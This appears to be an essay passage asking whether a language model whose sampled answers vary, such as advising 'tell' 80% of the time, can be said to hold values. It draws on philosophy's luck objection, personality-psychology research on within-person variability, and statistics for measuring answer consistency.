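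1. Let eᵢ = −ln uᵢ. The chance that eᵢ exceeds any positive number t is the chance that uᵢ is below exp(−t), which is exp(−t). Waiting times follow this pattern when an alarm is equally likely to go off at every moment, at an average rate of once per unit of time.
2. Let rᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T). The token's total, zᵢ / T + gᵢ, then equals −ln(eᵢ / rᵢ), so the highest total belongs to the token with the smallest eᵢ / rᵢ.
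3. Dividing a waiting time by rᵢ is the same as making the alarm go off rᵢ times as often. Choosing the highest total therefore amounts to setting one alarm for each token and choosing whichever goes off first.
4. At every moment, each alarm's chance of going off is proportional to its rate. The first to go off is therefore alarm i with probability rᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼ, which is exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T), the softmax formula.

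With odds of 4 to 1 at temperature 1, the logit of "tell" is higher than that of "withhold" by ln 4, or about 1.39. The model answers "withhold" only when the noise for "withhold" exceeds the noise for "tell" by more than that, which happens in 20% of runs. Suppose a tester saves the noise from all 100 runs, adds to the prompt that the friend has asked for honesty, and reruns it with the same noise. The addition raises the probability of "tell" to 0.9 and the logit gap to ln 9, or about 2.20. All 80 "tell" runs still give "tell", and about half of the 20 "withhold" runs switch to it.

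The three approaches give different results for a run that originally ended in "withhold":

| Approach | What the tester restores | Same prompt again | Prompt that raises "tell" to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | The seed | "Withhold" every time | Fixed by the seed and the order of the tokens |
| Idealised | Nothing random | "Withhold" in 20% of fresh runs | "Withhold" in 10% of runs |
| Gumbel | The saved noise | "Withhold" every time | "Withhold" in about 50% of runs |

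Beckers objects that the Gumbel method favours answers close to the original one for convenience, not because the model's probabilities require it. Many hidden mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. In one small example, two mechanisms match in every observable probability, but one gives a counterfactual a probability of 0 and the other gives it a probability of 1. The probabilities alone therefore cannot determine what the model would have told a particular user if the prompt had been different. The rest of the argument uses the idealised approach because only that approach reproduces Alice's situation, in which the same starting point leads to different outcomes.

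### Why this answer and not the other

Alfred Mele's version of the objection compares possible worlds rather than replays. In Widerker and Schnall's retelling (*On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, 2015), a goddess called Diana wants to create free agents, so she leaves their decisions undetermined. One of them, Joe, judges that a certain act would be best and decides to do it. In another possible world, with the same laws and exactly the same past, he decides against it. Nothing before the decision explains the difference, so it is just luck. Luck excludes control, so Joe does not decide freely in the other world. The libertarians Mele has in mind say that a free agent could freely have done otherwise, so by their standard Joe's actual decision was not free either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, Mele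 discusses this argument but rejects its conclusion.

Neil Levy holds that nobody is responsible for a choice that has no contrastive explanation, which is an explanation of why someone did one thing and not another. A man's greed may explain why he stole a necklace, but if he also had strong moral reasons to leave it alone, his greed may not explain why he stole it instead of walking away.

Widerker and Schnall reply that Levy confuses the fact that the man is responsible for stealing instead of walking away with the explanation of why he did one rather than the other. People would still blame him if they knew that he understood the theft was wrong and could have refrained, even if nobody could explain why he acted on his greed. This seems right about blame, but it gives less support to a claim about values, because a claim about what someone values is partly a claim about why they act as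 they do.

When one run of a model ends in "tell" and another in "withhold", the difference has a complete contrastive explanation on the literal reading, unlike the difference between Joe's two decisions. The random number was 0.41 in the first run and 0.86 in the second. But this explanation has nothing to do with candour, since the generator would have produced the same numbers if the user had asked about train times. A critic who demands a contrastive explanation must want one that refers to what the model favours. No such explanation is possible, because everything the model favours was the same in both runs.

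The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply, developed by Franklin, that reasons can account for an undetermined choice by raising its probability. A desire for money accounts for the decision to steal, and a desire to act rightly would have accounted for the decision not to. Similarly, considerations of trust account for the model's "tell" answers, and considerations of kindness account for its "withhold" answers. This makes both answers intelligible and explains why "tell" is more common. But both sets of considerations were present in every run, so they cannot explain why the model gave one user one answer and the next user the other.

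### Replies that defend each single choice

Robert Kane's reply concerns what the agent is trying to do. In an example of his that Cogley uses, Anne is hurrying to an important meeting when she sees an assault, and she is torn between stopping to help and carrying on. Kane argues that she is making two efforts at once, one towards each choice, so whichever she makes, she succeeds in something she was trying to do. He compares her to a man who tries to shatter a glass tabletop. Even if it is undetermined whether his blow will break the glass, he can be responsible for breaking it if it does.

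The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to Kane's account. The first is that it hardly seems rational to try to make two incompatible choices at the same time. The second is that the man who breaks the tabletop is responsible because he freely tried to break it, so Kane still has to explain what makes Anne's efforts free.

A sampler is an even harder case for Kane, because assigning a token a probability of 0.2 is not an effort to produce it. A weaker version of his idea still applies. If the "withhold" answers regularly appeal to the friend's feelings and the "tell" answers to trust, the model has tendencies towards both kindness and candour, and each answer follows one of them. That is a reason to attribute two competing values to the model, but it does not show that any particular "tell" answer appeared because candour outweighed kindness.

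In Cogley's account, Franklin replies that chance does not remove abilities. A person is able to do something if they do it in enough possible situations where the laws of nature are the same and they are much the same. Alice passes this test for lying and for telling the truth, and the 80–20 model passes it for both kinds of advice. Franklin adds that the replays only illustrate what it means for a choice to be undetermined, so they are not a further objection. He is right, and this applies to models too, since anyone who knew that "tell" had a probability of 0.8 already knew that repeated runs would give different answers.

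Markus Schlosser answers, again in Cogley's account, that having two abilities is not the same as being able to select which one to use. Whether anything in a person makes that selection is at least debatable. The question is settled for a model, because a random number determines the selection and the weights play no part in producing that number.

Widerker and Schnall argue more directly that people experience a decision as something they do, not as something that happens to them like a stray thought. An observer who watched Alice's replays would have the impression each time that the choice was up to her. They apply this to another of Mele's examples, in which Bob has to flip a coin at noon to start a football game and a gambler offers him a bribe to delay it. Bob tries as hard as he can to resist, but at noon he decides to delay. Mele asks how Bob can be to blame when his best efforts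 left the outcome open. Widerker and Schnall reply that this wrongly portrays Bob as someone who had done his part and could only wait to see what happened. On their view, he was still in control at noon and made the decision himself.

The picture of Bob that Widerker and Schnall call false is accurate for a sampler. Once a model has computed the probabilities for a token, its weights have no further influence on which token the software draws. The model may recover from a bad start in a long answer, but the software draws every token in the same way. Widerker and Schnall contrast a person's undetermined decision with a car that may or may not start. They say that the absence of a determining cause amounts to mere chance in the physical world, but leaves room for the person to act in a decision. By that distinction, a sampled token is a matter of chance, like whether the car starts. Their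 appeal to the experience of deciding doesn't answer the luck objection for models either, since nobody knows whether models have experiences.

In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo argues that even people's undetermined choices may be no better than the output of a randomising device. He imagines a machine that lights up red or white with equal probability when someone called Clara turns a key. Scientists have also hidden a smaller device in Clara's head which, when it works, randomises her decision whether to turn the key. Shabo doubts that anyone watching hundreds of replays could identify what makes the decision up to Clara when the device fails but not when it works. Defenders of free will can reply that ordinary human decisions do not come from known randomising mechanisms. This reply does not cover sampled answers, because they do come from such a mechanism. The objection therefore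 succeeds against the claim that the model, given its weights and the prompt, controls which of the two answers a user receives.

### The odds and the draw

Shabo makes an exception that matters for claims about values. Someone who sets the machine's controls can influence the probability of a red light, although nobody controls which light comes on once Clara has turned the key. Similarly, the weights, the prompt and the decoding settings fix the probability of each answer a language model might give, but which answer appears is a matter of luck.

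In the unwelcome-truth example, the sampled answer and the odds can vary independently. Changing only the seed can turn "tell" into "withhold" while the odds stay at 4 to 1. Changing the prompt can move the odds to 9 to 1 while most individual answers stay the same, as they did with the saved Gumbel noise. A lasting tendency stays the same when only the seed changes, so a claim about such a tendency is a claim about the odds, and sampled answers matter only as evidence for or against it.

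Unlike individual answers, the odds have contrastive explanations. The model's weights, settings and prompt explain why it answers "tell" 80 times in 100 rather than 50, and a tester can check this explanation by changing the prompt or comparing another model. *A New Role for Rollbacks* gives the similar example of a radioactive substance in which each atom has a 50% chance of decaying within a certain period. Which atoms decay is a matter of chance, but almost exactly half of them will, and the half-life is a stable property of the substance.

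*A New Role for Rollbacks* uses this kind of stability to argue against free will. Someone who freely chooses the colour of every pixel in a picture could have made a completely different picture. But if fixed probabilities govern Alice's choices, she cannot change the overall proportion of lies in a long series of replays. The paper concludes that she lacks the kind of ability to do otherwise that freedom requires, even in a single choice. Whatever this shows about freedom, it supports the claim that a model has stable values, because a proportion of answers that the model cannot change over many runs is what we would expect from a lasting tendency.

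Replies that focus on the odds of an action work better for models than replies that defend each single choice. Mele suggests that people can be responsible for the current odds of their actions because their past conduct shaped those odds. A young boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit even if he might have snatched it, and over the years many such decisions make some choices more likely than others. This account only partly fits models. In reinforcement learning, a model's own sampled answers change its later odds once they are rewarded, but developers choose the training data and rewards. Still, a model could have a firm tendency towards candour without being responsible for it, just as a person can be patient by temperament.

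In *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, Schlosser argues against Buchak that free choices must have at least rough probabilities. A rational agent's reasons tend to influence choices roughly in proportion to how strong they seem to the agent. If Alice thinks the case for telling the truth is much stronger than the case against it, her reasons should make her much more likely to tell the truth. Schlosser presents this as a problem for libertarians, but it also explains how probabilities can reflect what an agent cares about. A tester can look for the same pattern in a model. If adding a good reason for candour to the prompt raises the odds of "tell", and adding an irrelevant fact does not change them, then the odds respond to reasons as one would expect if the model valued candour.

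Cogley's test compares how often an agent makes a choice across replays with the agent's commitments. Anne, who is torn, helps the victim in about half of her replays. Jan also helps in about half, although she firmly believes that she should help and has resolved to do so. Stan has the same commitment as Jan and helps 978 times in 1,000. Cogley concludes that Anne and Stan have control, because their choices match what they care about, while Jan's weakness of will impairs hers. Choosing differently in a replay is a defect only when the agent does it more often than their commitments would suggest.

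On this test, an 80–20 split may be a good sign or a bad one. If the model's other answers show that it treats the case for telling as only moderately stronger than the case for withholding, the split fits that judgement, and the model resembles Anne. If they show that it treats candour as clearly more important here, the 20 "withhold" answers resemble Jan's lapses. A tester therefore needs evidence of the commitment beyond the split and the model's report, which Freedman and Toni found unreliable.

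Temperature complicates the comparison. Stan's odds of helping are about 44 to 1. If he were a language model, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would cut those odds to about 6.7 to 1, so he would help only about 87 times in 100 without any change in his weights. A careless operator can therefore make a well-trained model behave like Jan, which means that control in Cogley's sense belongs to the weights and the sampling settings together.

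As the model writes an answer, each word drawn by chance helps set the odds for the rest. In the earlier example of opening words, the chance of "tell" is 40% before the first token and 100% after "Honestly". A claim about odds should therefore specify the point in the conversation where they apply. A claim about the model in general should use the odds at the start of a new conversation.

The luck objection thus threatens only some claims about values. It does not affect "this model usually favours candour", which concerns the odds. It does count against "this user was told the truth because the model puts candour first", since the same model with the same priorities would have told one user in five to keep quiet. A claim such as "the model never advises withholding" is false whenever that answer has any chance of appearing, regardless of the luck objection. The critic's argument needs the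 premise that a model has no value on a matter unless its separate answers express one, but it lacks that premise, and a value can show in the odds even when chance determines every answer.

### Whether a value has to settle each case

A critic can accept all this and still deny that a tendency to give some answers more often than others is a value. Values are supposed to guide choices. If someone who values honesty is asked a direct question by a friend and knows every relevant fact, honesty should settle how they answer. If a model's honesty only makes one answer likelier and leaves the rest to a random number, it has failed to settle the choice when it was needed, because the user receives only one answer.

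A comparison with people strengthens this counterargument. An extravert who stays at home one evening in five usually has a reason, such as tiredness or rain, and an honest person who lies may have been frightened. The 20 "withhold" answers can't be explained this way, because the circumstances were identical in all 100 runs. The model's regard for candour, whatever it amounts to, was fully present in every run and still didn't prevent those 20 answers.

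However, requiring a value to settle every case has implausible results. Numerical noise aside, a model with odds of only 51 to 49 in favour of "tell" would meet the requirement at temperature 0, because it would always answer "tell", while a model with odds of 99 to 1 would fail it at temperature 1. It would be strange to conclude that the first model holds the value more firmly. The critic could instead require a value to settle the case by a wide margin, but the odds determine the margin, so the critic would be conceding that the odds are what matter.

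People's values don't settle every case either. Someone who cares about both honesty and kindness may find the two evenly balanced when a friend asks about her wedding dress an hour before the ceremony. Tossing a coin to decide would not show that the person lacked either value. Anne is in this position, and the 80–20 model may be too, if the prompt leaves out whether the friend wants to know the truth or could act on it.

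The counterargument is strongest where the value should decide the answer. Suppose the prompt makes clear that the friend has asked for the truth, needs it to make a medical decision and will be harmed by silence. A model that puts candour before comfort should then almost never answer "withhold". If it did so 20 times in 100, the critic would be right to say that it valued candour too little to be described as putting it before comfort. The problem would be the odds of only 4 to 1 in such a clear case rather than the random sampling, since a model with odds of 10,000 to 1 would sample its tokens in the same way.

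## What the psychology of within-person variability offers

Personality psychologists have dealt with a similar problem in people. Someone can be talkative at a party and silent in a seminar the next morning, and for a time many psychologists took such changes as evidence that traits do not exist. Most now accept that a person can have a stable trait and still vary a great deal from moment to moment. This gives some support to the claim that an 80–20 model values candour, but the support is limited because people vary largely when their circumstances change, whereas the model varies when only the random draw changes.

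### The dispute over traits and situations

In 1968, the psychologist Walter Mischel intensified the dispute with a review of studies that compared people's behaviour across situations, including Hartshorne and May's 1928 work on deceit. If honesty were a strong general trait, the people who cheated least in one setting should also have cheated least in the next. Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* reports that the correlations in these studies were no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one behaviour that the other accounts for, so even 0.4 leaves 84% unexplained.

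Situationists concluded that the immediate situation determines most of what people do, and that psychologists should study how people react to situations. Defenders of traits, such as Seymour Epstein, replied that each person's behavior varies around a different central point, which becomes visible only in averages over many occasions.

William Fleeson tested both positions on the same data. *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001) reports three studies in which participants rated their current behaviour several times a day during two to three weeks of ordinary life. The ratings covered five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. Each rating records a momentary state, and one person's ratings together form a distribution.

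The situationists were right about single moments. The typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait, and their state at one moment poorly predicted their state at another. One person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people, and as much as happiness and distress did. W. W. Norton's *Traits and Types*, a textbook chapter, plots five distributions for a typical individual on a scale from 1 to 7, with peak heights between 0.38 and 0.51. A bell curve's peak height is about 0.4 divided by its standard deviation, so this person's ratings had standard deviations of roughly 0.8 to 1 point.

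The defenders of traits were right that a person's average is stable. Fleeson found that participants' averages in one week typically correlated at around 0.9 with their averages in another, which is among the highest correlations in psychology. How much a person varied was also stable, so people who varied widely in one half of the data tended to do so in the other. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as the whole distribution of a person's states, and the average as only one feature of it.

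### Separating trait, state and error

The within-person standard deviation measures how widely one person varies. If person i gives ratings xᵢₜ on k occasions, with average x̄ᵢ, it is:

sᵢ = √[ Σₜ (xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ)² / (k − 1) ]

Ratings of 2, 4 and 6 have an average of 4 and squared deviations of 4, 0 and 4. These add up to 8, and dividing by 2 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 2.

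The intraclass correlation, or ICC, compares that variation with the differences between people. It is the share of all the variation in single ratings that comes from stable differences between people:

ICC = between-person variance / (between-person variance + within-person variance)

The ICC would be 1 if nobody ever varied and 0 if everyone had the same long-run average. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), the ICCs for momentary states ranged from 0.48 for extraversion to 0.58 for agreeableness, so about half of the variation was within people.

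Within-person variation can be a real change in the person or a mistake in the measurement. Latent state-trait theory separates the two:

Yᵢₜ = τᵢ + σᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the score of person i on occasion t, τᵢ is the stable trait, σᵢₜ is the effect of that occasion on that person, and εᵢₜ is measurement error. A researcher needs at least two measurements on each occasion to tell σ from ε, because a bad mood affects both measurements while a slip of the pen affects only one.

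Studies that skip this step can overstate how much people change. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, scored three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users on 26 psychological dimensions. They attribute 72–74% of the variation to users' changing states, but that figure also includes error. They rule out noise because the ICCs were similar across dimensions and across two scoring methods. However, a similar amount of noise in every score would also produce similar ICCs, and the two methods' scores for the same dimension correlated at only 0.06 on average. Error may therefore account for much of the 72–74%.

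The Spearman–Brown formula explains how single moments can be so unreliable and weekly averages so reliable. Reliability is how far repeated measurements agree. If one occasion has reliability r, the average of k occasions has reliability:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose r is 0.3, so that stable differences between people account for 0.3 of the variance and everything else for 0.7. Averaging ten occasions leaves the 0.3 unchanged but divides the 0.7 by ten, because independent variations partly cancel out. The reliability becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 0.81, matching the formula's 3 / 3.7. With 21 occasions, or three a day for a week, it reaches 0.9. The same people can therefore show a correlation of 0.3 between single acts and 0.9 between weekly averages, though averaging doesn't make their next single act any easier to predict.

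### Reasons for varying

Fleeson also found that people's variation was partly a response to their circumstances. People acted more or less extraverted depending on the time of day and how many others were present, and those who reacted more strongly to such cues also varied more. Jayawickreme, Fleeson and colleagues (2021), in *Personality Dynamics*, describe how whole trait theory builds on this by giving a trait two sides. The descriptive side is the distribution of a person's states, and the explanatory side consists of the goals, beliefs and reactions to situations that produce those states. For example, a new employee's goals might explain why she chats to everyone on Monday, to make friends, and keeps quiet on Tuesday, to meet a deadline.

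Mischel and Yuichi Shoda went further in 1995, arguing that much of personality lies in a person's if-then signature, the pattern linking particular situations to particular responses. Two people could have the same average anxiety and still be quite different, if one is anxious when a manager criticises her but not when a friend does, and the reverse is true of the other.

Signatures matter for models too, because an overall average can hide differences between them. Suppose two models each recommend telling a friend the unwelcome truth in 80% of answers, and the friend has asked for honesty in half the prompts. The first model recommends it 95% of the time when the friend has asked for honesty and 65% of the time otherwise. The second recommends it 65% of the time when the friend has asked and 95% otherwise. The first model's recommendations appear to depend on what the friend wants, while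 the second model's pattern is hard to make sense of.

Jayawickreme and colleagues also describe an account of behaviour in which extreme situations push nearly everyone towards the same response, so personality matters most in moderate ones. If this holds for language models, a prompt about a friend's urgent medical decision will show whether a model meets a minimum standard of candour, but it will barely distinguish one model from another. Prompts with reasonable arguments on both sides would distinguish models better.

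### Where the comparison with people fails

Each of the psychologists' terms has a rough counterpart in a language model:

| In people | Closest counterpart in a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The weights with their settings and system prompt | An operator can change the settings and prompt at any time |
| Situation | The user's prompt and the conversation so far | A tester can repeat it exactly |
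| Occasion | One fresh conversation | Nothing carries over from earlier ones, unless the product stores memories |

The last two differences are the most serious. Fleeson's participants rated themselves on Monday morning and again on Monday night. By then their company and moods had changed, and they remembered the morning. When a tester sends the unwelcome-truth prompt 100 times, τ and σ stay the same and only a random term varies. Harry and Feng (2026) make the same separation in *Personas Are Not People*, a study of simulated people, by giving a model's sampling noise its own term, independent of the person and the situation.

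*A theory of states and traits--revised* lists four facts that any such theory has to respect: observations are fallible, they always happen in some situation, they always depend on a particular method, and everyone has a past. The first three apply easily enough to models. The fourth applies differently because every new conversation with a model has the same past, its training and system prompt.

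The human counterpart of repeated sampling would be van Inwagen's replays of Alice's choice. Psychologists can't run these replays, so Fleeson's data don't show how much a person would vary if nothing changed. People might do the same thing every time. It is therefore a mistake to excuse a model's 80–20 split on the grounds that people vary at least as much. Most of the variation psychologists measure in people corresponds to variation in a model's answers across different prompts and conversations.

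Models also seem to vary more than people in some ways and less in others. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' scores on personality questionnaires changed more from one test to the next than people's did. This may be partly because people can remember their previous answers, while a model in a fresh conversation can't. But Harry and Feng found that models playing people with fixed written profiles behaved almost the same in every situation, far more so than real people do.

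The ICC also needs careful interpretation, because it describes a group and not an individual. If a tester scores "tell" as 1 and "withhold" as 0, and compares the 80–20 model with one that answers "tell" 60% of the time, the ICC for single answers is only 0.05, because the two models' answers overlap so much. If the second model answers "tell" 20% of the time instead, the ICC is 0.36. Averaging ten answers gives a reliability of 0.33 in the first comparison and 0.85 in the second. Reliability differs even though the 80–20 model is the same in both comparisons, so it isn't a property of that model alone.

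### Why spread is hard to interpret

Fleeson found that some people are consistently more variable than others, which suggests measuring how much a model's responses vary as a trait in its own right. Two problems make this difficult.

The first is that spread on a bounded scale depends on the average. Someone whose ratings average 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 could have a standard deviation as high as 3, by alternating between 1 and 7. Someone who averages 6.5 cannot exceed about 1.7, because the ratings have little room above the average. *How Stable, Really?* reports that in studies by Fleeson and Gallagher, people with higher levels of a trait tended to vary less, and this limit may be part of the reason. With only two possible answers, the average completely determines the spread. If p is the probability of "tell", the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so measuring the spread of the 80–20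 model adds no information beyond the 80%.

The second problem is temperature, which has no obvious human equivalent. In the unwelcome-truth example, the same weights give a different spread at each of the temperatures considered earlier:

| Temperature | "Tell" answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.47 |

A small spread may therefore mean that a model has a firm tendency, or only that its operator chose a low temperature. Comparing the spreads of two models makes sense only if the tester knows both temperatures and accounts for the averages.

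### Is sampling variation error, or part of the trait?

Researchers disagree about how to treat the variation that remains when the prompt stays the same. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies the standards of psychological testing to language models and calls this variation "measurement irrelevant". On this view it is error, like the small differences between repeated readings on a kitchen scale, and researchers should average it away. Error lowers a measure's reliability, and the measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of that reliability. If a measure taken on one occasion has a reliability of 0.3, it can correlate at most 0.55 with another measure, while the average of ten occasions can reach 0.90.

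By contrast, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that a model's values are a distribution and that reducing them to one average discards important information. Fleeson's view of human traits seems to support them. For example, two models might rate the importance of candour from 1 to 7, with one always answering 4 and the other answering 1 half the time and 7 the other half. Both would average 4, but the second would never give a moderate answer.

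Fleeson's argument applies only partly to language models. Fleeson treats human variation as more than error because its amount is stable and because it responds to circumstances. Sampling variation can be stable in amount if the settings stay fixed, but it cannot respond to circumstances, since these are the same in every run. Variation across prompts can meet both conditions, so Fleeson's work gives a good reason to study how a model's odds change with the situation, but not to read meaning into which of 100 identical requests produced a "withhold".

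The two views are largely compatible. A claim about a lasting tendency concerns the odds of each answer, as the luck objection showed, so the individual draw can count as error while the odds count as part of the trait. For a question with two possible answers, the average of many samples estimates the odds, so averaging loses no information. For a scale with more than two options, a researcher should report the whole distribution as well as the average.

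Lin adds two warnings that both sides can accept. Setting the temperature to 0 makes tests agree almost perfectly, but it may be the setting least like ordinary use. Sampling 1,000 answers from one model shows how often it gives each answer to that prompt, to within about 2.5 percentage points for the 80–20 model, but provides no more information about other prompts or other models than a single participant would.

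### Testing the claims of "swing" and "rigidity"

Zhang and colleagues find it paradoxical that models "swing", giving different answers to the same question or to slight rewordings of it, yet also show "rigidity", returning to certain positions even when someone tries to correct them. Fleeson's results make this less puzzling, because people's individual actions vary widely while their average behavior hardly changes.

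The evidence for swing under identical prompts comes from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both now old. The models predicted emojis for tweets, five times per tweet at a temperature of 0.2, and gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the queries, though they were highly consistent on mathematics questions. At that temperature, the 80–20 model's odds would be 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1, and it would give five identical answers more than 99% of the time. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests that the leading answers had nearly equal probabilities. Such near-ties are unsurprising for emojis, since several may suit a tweet equally well, so the disagreement is weak evidence about values.

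To show rigidity, Zhang and colleagues subtract accuracy (how often an answer is correct) from consistency (how often the model gives its most frequent answer). The gap on the emoji task was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3. But the gap cannot be negative, because a model cannot give the correct answer more often than its most frequent one. A large gap shows that a model's most frequent answers are often wrong, but not that they resist correction, since nobody tried to correct them in this test. In a more relevant experiment on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, prompts alone shifted most of the values the researchers measured. Tradition was an exception in both models.

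In the much larger main study, each of 106 models answered 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, in 625 imagined settings. The settings combined economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social rank, each at five levels. Zhang and colleagues converted the answers into scores on ten basic values, such as power, security and benevolence, and did the same for about 95,000 human respondents. They report that 11 of 21 representative models had less variance than the least varied national population, and conclude that models' values "crystallize" into a narrow core.

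This comparison is between two different quantities. The national figure measures how much people in a country differ from one another. The figure for a model appears to measure how much one model's scores change across the 625 settings, because the method produces one set of scores for each model in each setting. The human equivalent would be the variation in one person's scores if that person took the whole survey in 625 imagined settings. If everyone in a country held firm but opposing views, each citizen's scores would vary less than scores across the country, but this would not show that the citizens' values had crystallised. Averaging over many questions also makes a person's scores more stable, much as averaging over a week does, so an ordinary person's variation might well fall below the national minimum too.

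The figure for a model doesn't measure how much its answers vary under identical prompts either. The scoring formula weights each possible answer by its probability, which averages out the random draws before the variance is calculated. A model with a 51–49 split between two opposing answers could therefore score much the same as one that always gave a middling answer.

Zhang and colleagues have better evidence about where models' averages lie. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most of the models were further than that from even the closest country. That threshold is too low for judging a single respondent, because averaging over a population cancels out most individual differences. The average distance between people in the study is 0.527. The closed-source models were on average 0.984 from the global human average, and the open-source models 0.752. These distances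 suggest that many models have an unusual average position on survey questions, which could be true whether their answers vary a little or a lot around that average.

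## How to sample a model and measure its consistency

A tester can measure how much a model's answers vary around their average by asking the same question many times under recorded conditions. Most guidance on how to do this is about tests of capability. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which include tests of values. Much of its advice still applies to them. An important exception is adjusting prompts until a model performs as well as it can, which capability testers often do. A tester who did this for candour would learn how candid a clever prompt can make the model, not how candid it is with ordinary users.

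### Setting up the test

The tester first writes down the claim and everything that identifies the model: the exact version, the company serving it, the system prompt, the decoding settings and the reasoning effort. The serving company matters because, as NAAIMES warns, two companies can get materially different results from the same weights, for example if one stores them with fewer digits to save memory.

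A tester should use the settings that users get when the claim is about a product, and try several settings when it is about the weights. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) repeated a test of value-laden choices at three temperatures on four models and compared how often each model chose each value. The chi-squared statistic, which grows as the distributions move apart, was between 1.1 and 5.9, below the 28.9 needed for significance at the 5% level. Temperature therefore made little difference to the overall mix of values, although answers to single scenarios could have changed and cancelled out.

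The tester should also check that the settings took effect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k sent to Claude Opus 4.7. A tester who requested temperature 0 through OpenRouter could mislabel answers that were sampled at the default temperature. If a model's answers vary equally at two very different temperatures, the setting may not have reached the model.

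Each question, or item, should have its own conversation, because items in the same prompt affect one another. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), models rated ten items at a time on a scale from −10 to 10, and repeated ratings of the same item varied with the other items in the prompt, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. The tester should also try out wordings on a few spare items that won't count towards the result, to reduce the risk of adjusting a prompt until it gives the expected answer.

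The tester then decides how to code the answers, before seeing any of those that will be counted. For the unwelcome-truth question, the codes might be "tell", "withhold", "depends" and "refusal". The tester also needs a rule for borderline cases. If 15 of the 80 "tell" answers advise waiting until after the friend's wedding, a strict coder could count them as "withhold", which would change an 80–20 split to 65–35.

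### Drawing the samples

Every sample needs a new conversation with identical text, with memory features off and no stored answers from earlier requests. If the tester controls the seed, each run should use a different one. Recording the seeds may not be enough to reproduce every answer, because a seed does not control numerical differences that come from the server (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). The tester should keep the full text of every answer so that someone else can check how the answers were coded.

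Refusals need to be counted separately. If a model refuses to advise in 60 of 100 runs, says "tell" in 32 and says "withhold" in 8, the most informative report is that it refused 60% of the time and recommended telling in 80% of the runs where it gave advice. The second figure is based on only 40 answers, so it is less precise than the 80% in the running example.

### What each statistic measures

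In these formulas, pₖ is the share of answers with code k, n is the number of samples, and m is the number of values in a ranking.

| Statistic | Formula | 80–20 case | Claim it helps to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest answer | Largest pₖ | 0.80 | The model usually gives this answer |
| Agreement | Σ pₖ² | 0.68 | Two users who ask the same question get the same answer |
| Entropy | −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ | 0.72 bits | The model concentrates on a few of many possible answers |
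| 95% Wilson interval | Given below | 0.71 to 0.87 | The true probability of "tell" lies in this range |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) | Needs a ranking | The model orders its values the same way each time |

The share of runs that give the most common answer is the easiest measure of consistency to understand, but it depends on the number of options. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations moral questions about healthcare, ten times per condition, and found median shares between 63% and 84%. It compares these with a chance level of 20% for five options, which is too low because the most common of ten random answers will usually appear more than twice. A model choosing at random, with equal probability, among five options would average about 38%. The models were still well above chance, but by less than the 20% baseline suggests.

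Agreement is the chance that two samples match. In the 80–20 case, both samples are "tell" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are "withhold" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so agreement is 0.68. About a third of pairs of users would therefore get opposite advice.

Entropy is 0 when every answer is the same and reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of options, when all options are equally common. With two options the maximum is 1 bit. Some researchers use natural logarithms, which turn 0.72 bits into 0.50, so a report should give the unit. Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the answers are, so an even split between "definitely tell" and "probably tell" has the same entropy as one between "definitely tell" and "definitely withhold". When there are only two options, the first three statistics can all be calculated from the same number, so reporting all of them adds no information.

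An interval shows how precisely the samples pin down the probability. The simplest margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share of "tell". If ten answers out of ten are "tell", this gives a margin of zero, as if ten runs could prove that the model never says anything else. The Wilson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) sets out for small samples, avoids the problem:

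[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. A result of 10 out of 10 then gives an interval from 0.72 to 1, and 80 out of 100 gives 0.71 to 0.87. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to show that the bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the data, is often inaccurate in small samples.

Rank correlation applies when each run produces a whole ordering of values, or value profile. The formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a value's ranks in two runs and n is the number of values. Suppose one run ranks candour, kindness, fairness, loyalty and ambition in that order, and another swaps the first two. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. With more than two runs, researchers average the correlation over all pairs of runs, as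 *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) did with ten long answers per question. A high average supports the claim that the overall ordering is stable. It gives weaker support to the claim that candour comes before kindness, because the correlation in the example is 0.9 even though those two values changed places.

### Stable odds and changing answers

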